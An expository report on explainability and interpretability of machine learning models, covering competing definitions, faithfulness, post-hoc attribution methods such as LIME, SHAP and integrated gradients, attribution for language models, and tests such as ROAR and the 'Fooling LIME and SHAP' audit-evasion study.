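# Explainability and interpretability of machine learning models, and why explanations are tested by intervening inside the model

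## What do "explainability" and "interpretability" mean?

Explainability and interpretability are the usual names for the study of how machine learning models arrive at their outputs. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Such models now influence who receives a loan, which patients doctors treat first and which prisoners get parole, and the people affected often want to know more than the result. The law sometimes entitles them to an explanation. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) cites rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act that require lenders to disclose the principal reasons for turning an applicant down.

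A high score on test data does not remove the need for an explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that lowered their death rate.

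Researchers agree much more on the need for explainability and interpretability than on what the terms mean. Some use them as synonyms, and those who distinguish between them do so in different ways.

### A network and its numbers

Neural networks are the hardest models to explain. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x (such as the pixels of a photograph or codes that stand for pieces of text) and returns an output y. In symbols, this is y = f_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. To get from x to y, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input.

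A toy case makes the difference concrete. Suppose a network receives two temperatures, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The weights are the multipliers, all 1 or −1. The activations are h₁ and h₂. For temperatures of 20 and 17 degrees, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 3. A reader can see that this network returns the gap between the two temperatures, and that h₁ holds the amount by which the first is warmer.

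A large language model uses the same kind of arithmetic, but it has billions of weights, and nobody can understand it just by reading them. Its developers choose the training procedure, which determines how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Someone can print every weight, record every activation and repeat the whole calculation exactly, and still not know which part of it makes the model choose one word over another.

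The phrase "black box" can mean that people lack access to a system's inner workings or that they can't understand them. A draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses a separate term for each meaning. A "closed box" is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An "opaque box" is a system that does not contain its decision process in an intelligible form. According to a note in the draft, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible. A model is therefore no longer a closed box once its developer publishes all the weights, but it remains just as opaque.

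### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation of an opaque model can be wrong without its reader being able to tell. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process human language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

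It is easy to produce an explanation that is plausible but not faithful to the model's computation. A developer can train one model to make decisions and another to write explanations that imitate ones people have written. These explanations will read well, but nothing guarantees that they match the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, who could rely on it without good reason.

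An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that supposedly highlights the words that mattered to a model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Although every highlight is false, people who work with this system will do better at their task because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers.

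Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with a human expert's reasons also fails, because it tests the explanation against what the model ought to have done. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it will always be wrong on some input. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions, and that the results can change from one task or model to the next.

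An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be unfaithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, but never uses race itself. A second model, fitted to imitate the first, could predict from race and agree with the original on most people, while misdescribing how the original works. Rudin suspects this flaw in a well-known analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. That may be true, but COMPAS is proprietary, and the imitation could not establish what the tool itself computes.

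### Where different authors draw the line

Lipton's 2016 paper found that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning at all, and divided what people meant by it into two. One part is transparency, which concerns how the model works, and it comes in three strengths:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
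- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always reaches a single solution.

The temperature network passes the first two tests easily. Size matters more here than the type of model. Lipton observes that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The other part of Lipton's division is post-hoc explanation, which is useful information drawn from a model after training, such as a sentence of justification, a picture or a set of similar past cases. Such an explanation need not reveal how the model works. It is the only kind people give of themselves, and Lipton warns that a developer who optimises for it may produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

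Lipton uses "interpretability" to cover both readable models and explanations added afterwards, while Rudin gives each its own word. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one designed within constraints that let people follow it, such as a list of three rules about age and past crimes. "Explainable" machine learning leaves the black box as it is and adds a second model to account for it. Rudin, who favours readable models for high-stakes decisions, would not call the second model's output an explanation and proposes "summaries of predictions" instead. On this usage interpretability belongs to a model's design, so a researcher who analyses the inside of a finished network does not make it interpretable, even if the analysis succeeds.

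The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two terms differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as what the output means given the system's purpose. Explainability is about how the system made a decision, while interpretability is about why it did and what that means for the user. Broniatowski's report, which NIST published two years earlier, gives the psychology behind this distinction and an example. When a warning light comes on in a car, the explanation is that the car's programming detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. The distinction is sensible, but it puts the mechanism under "explainability", which is nearly the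 reverse of how researchers who study the insides of networks tend to use the terms. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

The ISO/IEC specification, published in September 2025, instead uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for methods that go by either name. The published text is for sale, so the wording discussed here comes from the free preview of the March 2025 draft and may differ from the final version. The draft defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. An explanation is the result of expressing those reasons in a form people can understand, and an interpretation is the result of a person understanding them.

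The ISO/IEC draft allows two kinds of "reasons" for a decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision process. A justification is information sufficient for choosing that decision, with no assumption about what caused it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the bank tells the applicant that the reason is several missed payments. If missed payments are enough for a refusal under the bank's policy, that reply is a justification but not the rationale. ISO/IEC counts the expression of either one as an explanation, so an explanation in this sense can be sound and relevant but entirely unfaithful to the model.

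Many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, as Jacovi and Goldberg say they do in a footnote. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys of the field, and found no agreement on what the terms mean. They quoted three incompatible definitions and added their own. The disagreement remained in 2026. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some researchers hold that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, some hold the reverse, and others treat the terms as equivalent.

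Practitioners may be a little more consistent than this literature suggests. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed fifteen people who work on language-processing systems in companies and universities. Seven considered the terms interchangeable, but ten associated explainability with accounts of a model's output regardless of its inner workings, and ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its internals. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common a usage is, but *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction, using interpretability for a model's internal behaviour and explainability for human-readable justifications of its outputs.

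### "Mechanistic", and the test that goes with it

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" as a more precise label for work on model internals, and the term first appeared in public in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that interpretability at the time mostly meant saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive, and that doubts about those maps were growing. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from the analysis of circuits, which are groups of connected components inside a network that together carry out some behaviour.

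The meaning of the new term, "mechanistic", then drifted as well. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings. The strictest requires the work to discover causal mechanisms in the network's intermediate stages, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. In the two social meanings, the term refers either to whatever a particular community of researchers publishes or to the whole field of interpretability. In 2024 they found that work under the label rarely mentioned causality, so the label didn't reliably show whether anyone had run a causal test.

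Recent definitions try to restore the strict sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires, among other things, that an explanation identify the causal process behind a behaviour and that evidence could prove it false. Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, set two criteria that are easier to apply. The analysis must examine the model's internals, meaning its weights, activations or components such as single neurons. It must also make causal claims based on interventions, in which the researcher sets an internal quantity to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run and observes what changes.

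The temperature network shows what the second criterion adds. If someone raises x₁ from 20 to 21 while x₂ stays at 17, the output rises from 3 to 4. This is useful information about how the output depends on the input, but it doesn't show what h₁ does. If h₁ holds the amount by which the first temperature exceeds the second, then forcing h₁ to zero should cut the output from 3 to 0 for the inputs 20 and 17, and should make no difference for 17 and 20, where h₂ produces the output. Both predictions are correct. If either had failed, the claim about h₁ would have been wrong, even if it looked plausible.

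Barez and colleagues offer their criteria as a definition of *mechanistic* interpretability, which they regard as one approach within interpretability. They use the broader term to include methods that don't examine a model's internals. The rest of this report uses both "interpretability" and "explainability" more narrowly. Interpretability means finding out how a model computes its outputs and testing claims about its internals by intervention. Explainability means accounting for a trained model's outputs, usually from the relation between inputs and outputs.

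Readers who prefer NIST's labels can use them without changing the distinction that matters here. Claims about how outputs depend on inputs can be tested by changing the inputs, while claims about what happens in between require changing something inside the model. How a technique is classified can depend on how researchers use it. A probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations, shows by itself only that the activations contain information about that property. Barez and colleagues count it as mechanistic once researchers use what it found to alter the activations and check the effect on the model's behaviour.

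## How do post-hoc methods explain a model by changing its inputs?

Anyone who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs can learn something about how the outputs depend on the inputs, but there are usually too many possible inputs to try them all. A 300-word film review has 2³⁰⁰ versions if any combination of words can be deleted, and even a tiny fraction of the results would be too much for a person to read. Post-hoc methods therefore try a selection of inputs and summarize the results, usually as a feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input (a word, a patch of an image, an applicant's income) by how much it contributed to one output.

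### LIME: fitting a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model can behave quite simply in the neighbourhood of one input, much as a curve looks straight from close up. LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood, known as a surrogate model, and the surrogate serves as the explanation. For a text classifier, the procedure runs as follows:

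1. Write the text as a row of ones, one for each distinct word in it.
2. Create many variants by setting randomly chosen ones to 0, which deletes those words. (For an image, the ones stand for patches of similar pixels, and a 0 greys out the patch.)
3. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few words to the weighted results.
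6. Read each coefficient as the score of its word.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is a variant and z′ is the same variant written as ones and zeros. L is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each weighted by π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω penalizes complexity. For text it is zero up to a limit of K words and infinite beyond that, so the surrogate can use at most K words.

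Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, however, the words to which LIME gave the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the dataset, which the accuracy figure could not show.

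A coefficient of 0.1 for "Posting" would mean that among variants of this message, the predicted probability of atheism is about 0.1 higher when the word is present. This may not hold for other messages. The result also depends on which features the user chose to switch on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of image patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the original input, no linear surrogate will fit it well. The user can measure how closely the surrogate matches the model on the variants, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting this measurement with the explanation.

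### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from game theory. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Imagine that the features arrive one at a time and that each gets credit for the change in output on its arrival. A feature's score is its average credit over every possible order of arrival:

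φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. Here d is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when feature i is added to S, and the fraction in front of it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

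Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have the following three properties. The scores and a base value add up to the output. A feature missing from the input scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall. The proof takes as given a function v that assigns a value to each combination of features, but defining v requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

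Most models cannot run with part of the input missing. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives the example of a loan model that accepts only valid salaries. To measure what an applicant's salary contributed, the analyst must replace it with another salary, and it is unclear which. The analyst can use a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average salary, or draw replacement values from real data and average the outputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known feature values, but when calculating it they often assume that features are independent, so the missing values can come from any case in the data.

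The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but each postcode in the data has only one income level. If the analyst draws incomes that match the known postcode, postcode gets half the credit, because knowing the postcode is enough to work out the income. If the analyst draws incomes at random, postcode scores zero, but the model has to process combinations of income and postcode that never occur. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite researchers who defend each choice. They consider the random draw more natural for debugging a model and the matching draw more natural for measuring how much a feature helps predict the output in real data.

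An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, which means about a million subsets for 20 features, so programs usually use a sample. One method draws random orderings, adds the features one at a time in each, and averages the change each feature makes. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, samples subsets instead and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orderings did for similar accuracy.

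### Two loan models with the same scores

Suppose a bank's model takes two yes/no features, x₁ for a steady income and x₂ for a guarantor, and outputs 1 to approve a loan or 0 to refuse it. One version of the model computes AND, so it approves only applicants who have both. Another computes OR and approves anyone who has at least one. An applicant with both has the input (1, 1), and both versions approve. With a baseline of (0, 0), an absent feature counts as 0, and the credit for each order of arrival is as follows:

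| Order of arrival | AND: credit to x₁ | AND: credit to x₂ | OR: credit to x₁ | OR: credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under AND, whichever feature arrives last turns a refusal into an approval. Under OR, whichever arrives first does so. The formula gives the same result. With two features, each possible set S has a weight of ½, so

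AND: φ₁ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5

OR: φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5

and x₂ scores the same by symmetry.

These scores are correct, and each pair adds up to 1, but they don't show whether the features had to be present together or could replace each other. An applicant who lost the guarantor would lose the loan under AND and keep it under OR, yet both versions give two scores of 0.5. One more number, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), would distinguish them, because it is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that individual Shapley values cannot show such synergies and redundancies, and describes an extension that also scores groups of features. The four outputs identify each version completely, so this information is available without opening the model, but it is lost when SHAP condenses them into two scores.

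Features with unequal effects can also get equal scores. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that each average zero. All three features get the same Shapley value, but setting X₂ or X₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting X₁ to zero lowers it by 1.

LIME gives the two loan models different scores only because it weights the variants unequally. Suppose the analyst fits the surrogate once to each of the four possible inputs, with no penalty for complexity, and halves an input's weight for every feature that is off. Both coefficients are then ⅔ for AND and ⅓ for OR. If all four inputs count equally, every coefficient is 0.5 again. If the weights fall off very steeply, the coefficients approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The models are the same throughout, so a reader needs to know the weighting to interpret the scores.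 Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the weightings behind LIME, SHAP and a related method, and conclude that none can be assumed better than the others in advance.

The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is an applicant with an income but no guarantor, x₂ gets all the credit under AND and none under OR.

### Occlusion and counterfactual explanations

Occlusion is simpler than LIME or SHAP. It involves hiding one part of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered part of an image with a grey square to find out whether a classifier was responding to the object in the picture or to its surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how to turn these changes into a heat map. The square moves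 across the whole image in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, and each position gets a colour according to the change it caused.

Each value in the map measures how much the model's output changed when a particular square covered that spot. The colour of the square is again a choice of baseline. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that comparing with grey makes grey pixels appear to have no effect, and comparing with a blurred copy makes the model appear to ignore colour.

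For the loan models, hiding one feature at a time gives each feature a score of 1 under AND and 0 under OR. Occlusion therefore distinguishes the two models, which SHAP scores the same, but it makes the OR model look like one that approves everybody. The same problem can occur with text. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective can be enough for a negative verdict. Their shared effect disappears only when both words are removed, so deleting one word at a time will miss it.

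With a counterfactual explanation, the analyst starts from the output and looks for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. The result is a second input and not a set of scores: had the applicant earned £30,000 instead of £27,000, the model would have approved the loan. Mittelstadt and colleagues set out the search as an optimisation problem:

min over c, max over λ: λ (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

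Here x is the original input, c is a candidate changed input, T is the output the analyst wants and d measures the distance between c and x. Maximising over λ raises the penalty for missing T until only inputs that reach T remain, and the search selects the closest of these to x. This version suits continuous quantities such as income. For text, Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a method that looks for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as pornographic.

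Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on c and confirming that the decision flips, so it is not an approximation of the model. It also distinguishes the two loan models, because changing either feature is enough for a refusal under AND, while OR requires changing both. But it describes only one other input, and several may be equally close, as with AND. Closeness depends on d, so somebody has to decide whether £1,000 of income is a larger change than a year of age. A true counterfactual may also be of little use if the applicant cannot act on it.

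### Gradients: using the weights without changing anything inside

Saliency maps and integrated gradients fall between methods that change a model's inputs and methods that intervene inside it. An analyst normally needs the weights to compute them, because the calculation works backwards through the network's layers. But it produces only derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and it leaves every activation at the value that each input produces.

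*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel in a saliency map by the derivative of a class's score with respect to that pixel. The derivative measures how fast the class score would change if the pixel changed very slightly, and analysts often ignore its sign. The derivatives are also the coefficients of a linear surrogate that matches the model only in an infinitely small neighbourhood of the image. For the network that returns the gap between two temperatures, the derivatives at 20 and 17 degrees are 1 and −1, because raising the first reading slightly widens the gap and raising the second narrows it.

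The derivative of a model's output with respect to a feature can be zero even when the output depends entirely on that feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

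Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ and collects derivatives along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average derivative for feature i along the path from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Multiplying this average by the change in the feature gives the feature's score. In the tiny network, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Computers approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value.

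"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the integrated gradients baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. For the two temperatures, a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 20 and −17, while a baseline of (17, 17) gives 3 and 0. Both pairs add up to the output of 3, but the first measures each reading's contribution relative to zero and the second relative to 17. Like SHAP, integrated gradients can give both loan models the same scores. With a baseline of zero, they give 0.5 and 0.5 for both AND, written as x₁x₂, and OR, written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

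These methods can still reveal what a model has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts the type of answer a question needs. The network sensibly took "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but it also took the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Although the calculation uses the weights, the result depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same derivatives, however differently they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of any attribution method, because training could have ended at either network and the scores should not depend on which. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, lack the property. That is a fair objection to them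 if the goal is to learn what the model's inputs contributed. But a method that has the property cannot, by design, distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) groups LIME, SHAP and saliency maps under the question of how a model transforms inputs into outputs, but these methods only show how the output varies with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the interactions between features or the logic the network employs.

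### Post-hoc methods on language models

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that people who use a language model through a company's interface cannot normally use gradient methods, because they do not have the model's weights. They can still change the prompt. The paper discusses LIME, leave-one-out (occlusion for single words) and TokenSHAP, a version of SHAP for prompts.

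All of these methods need a number to explain, but a language model returns text. TokenSHAP gets a number by comparing responses. As *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes it, the method omits different tokens (words or pieces of words) from the prompt, collects the model's responses and measures how similar the wording of each is to the response to the full prompt. If "sort" is removed from a request for code and the model no longer suggests sorting, "sort" gets a high score. But a response that makes the same point in other words would also count as a change. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) instead keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains when parts of the prompt are missing. This avoids comparing texts but requires access to the model's probabilities. *Visualizing token importance for black-box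 language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

Deleting words causes another problem, because the model may react to the broken sentence rather than to the missing word. Several papers try to avoid this. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to remove whole sentences. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a token's place in the prompt but lets any token in the vocabulary fill it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a method called MExGen to vary the passages a model receives with a question and find those that support its answer. It then turns the selected passages into a plain-language explanation.

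Kang and colleagues addressed the problem that the loan models illustrate with SPEX, a method that scores combinations of words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although it is the combination that is positive. If only "never" is masked, the model classifies the sentence as negative. An input with 100 features has about 79 million combinations of up to five, too many to test, but Kang and colleagues found that only a few tend to matter. SPEX can find those few with about 20,000 runs of the model by choosing carefully which features to mask. It does not need access to the model's weights, and they also used it to look for the sources of reasoning errors in GPT-4o mini, a commercial model.

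*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the twenty thousand runs needed to explain one output to about a tenth of that number. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Their program masks random sets of words, records the language model's outputs and trains a collection of small decision trees to predict them, because such trees learn this kind of pattern well. It then reads the important combinations off the trees. On four datasets, the result predicted the outputs for masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate did. Butler and colleagues say this shows which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave how the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability.

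Researchers also use attribution to study how language models respond to particular kinds of prompt. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) varies the components of a prompt and fits a regression to see which ones affect performance. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a method derived from layer-wise relevance propagation, to score the tokens of prompts that ask a model to design algorithms. *Shapley in Context* (2026) treats a model's output on financial text as a measure of risk and uses Shapley values to divide that measure among the sources of risk in the text. The paper lists the amount of computation required as a limitation.

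*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) limits that computation by using very few features. It gives a model survey questions with a scenario about inflation, and treats parts of the scenario, such as energy, as features. Each part is either active, with its value from the scenario, or passive, with an average value. This gives "missing" a clear meaning, which is hard to define for a single deleted word. The Shapley value for energy is the average change in the model's answer when energy moves from its average value to its scenario value.

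## How are post-hoc explanations tested from outside the model?

Nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare against, so even an odd result is hard to interpret. When a heat map highlights the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it, the method may have failed, or the model may be relying on the background. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on scoring explanations automatically and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The best-known tests work indirectly, by checking for something that should be true if the explanation is accurate.

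### Does the surrogate agree with the model?

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear surrogate, so the obvious check is whether the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on inputs near the original. A common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − m)²

where f is the model, g is the surrogate, m is the model's average output and the sums run over the variants z. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average.

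If all four possible inputs count equally, the best linear surrogate for the AND loan model is g = −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It is wrong by 0.25 on every input, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67. If the analyst compares only decisions, counting any surrogate output above 0.5 as an approval, the surrogate agrees with the model every time. The surrogate for the OR loan model is g = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which has the same R² and also gets every decision right. Both explanations therefore pass equally well, and the analyst can't use their scores to distinguish the two models.

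Agreement is also weak evidence of which features the model uses, as Rudin's example of a surrogate that relied on race showed. The check covers only the inputs the analyst tries, most of which are artificial.

### A classifier that recognised the artificial inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited that weakness. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods work by altering real records, and the altered records often look quite unlike real ones. The company can therefore build a classifier e that behaves differently on each:

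e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

In one experiment, the classifier f predicted reoffending from race alone, using ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants in Florida. The harmless classifier ψ used only an invented feature that was uncorrelated with race. Slack and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to tell real records from altered ones.

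They repeated the experiment with data on crime in 1,994 US communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants. For the crime data, f again used race. For the loan data, f used gender, and the decoy was an existing feature about loan payments. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack moved the top score away from race or gender when ψ used a single decoy.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
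|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
| US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool when ψ combined two decoys. The attack then removed race from first place for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, and Slack and colleagues think this spreads the credit over several features when no single one stands out.

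On held-out real records, the classifiers built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the biased classifier f, and those built to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases. The attack relied on a random forest to detect altered records. When the random forest could not tell them from real ones, both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race as the most important feature.

This fraud shows that an explanation built from artificial inputs can be worthless when the model's owner has a reason to cheat. Because it was deliberate, it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave this way. The classifier still decided real cases by race, so an auditor who compared its decisions for real defendants of different races would have found the bias. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that keeps the explanation methods.

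### Deleting the features with the highest scores

If an explanation has found the features that matter, removing them should make the model perform worse. In a deletion test, the analyst ranks the features of each input by score, replaces the top 10%, then the top 30% and so on with a neutral value, and records how fast the model's accuracy or confidence falls. In an insertion test, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, the analyst starts from a baseline such as a blurred image, adds the highest-scoring features first, and expects the prediction to recover quickly.

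Deleting parts of an input is easy, but a photograph full of grey holes or a sentence with missing words can cause the model to make mistakes simply because it is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

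Their test, known as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore adds retraining to deletion:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

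Several popular methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues tested them on three image collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. In every case, removing the pixels picked by plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than removing random pixels did. These methods also did no better than a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that finds edges in a picture without any model. The same methods had seemed to work when the model was not retrained.

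Only some methods that combine many maps did clearly better than chance. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from copies of the image with random noise added, did not help. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, helped a great deal. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they noticed that the two successful versions tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

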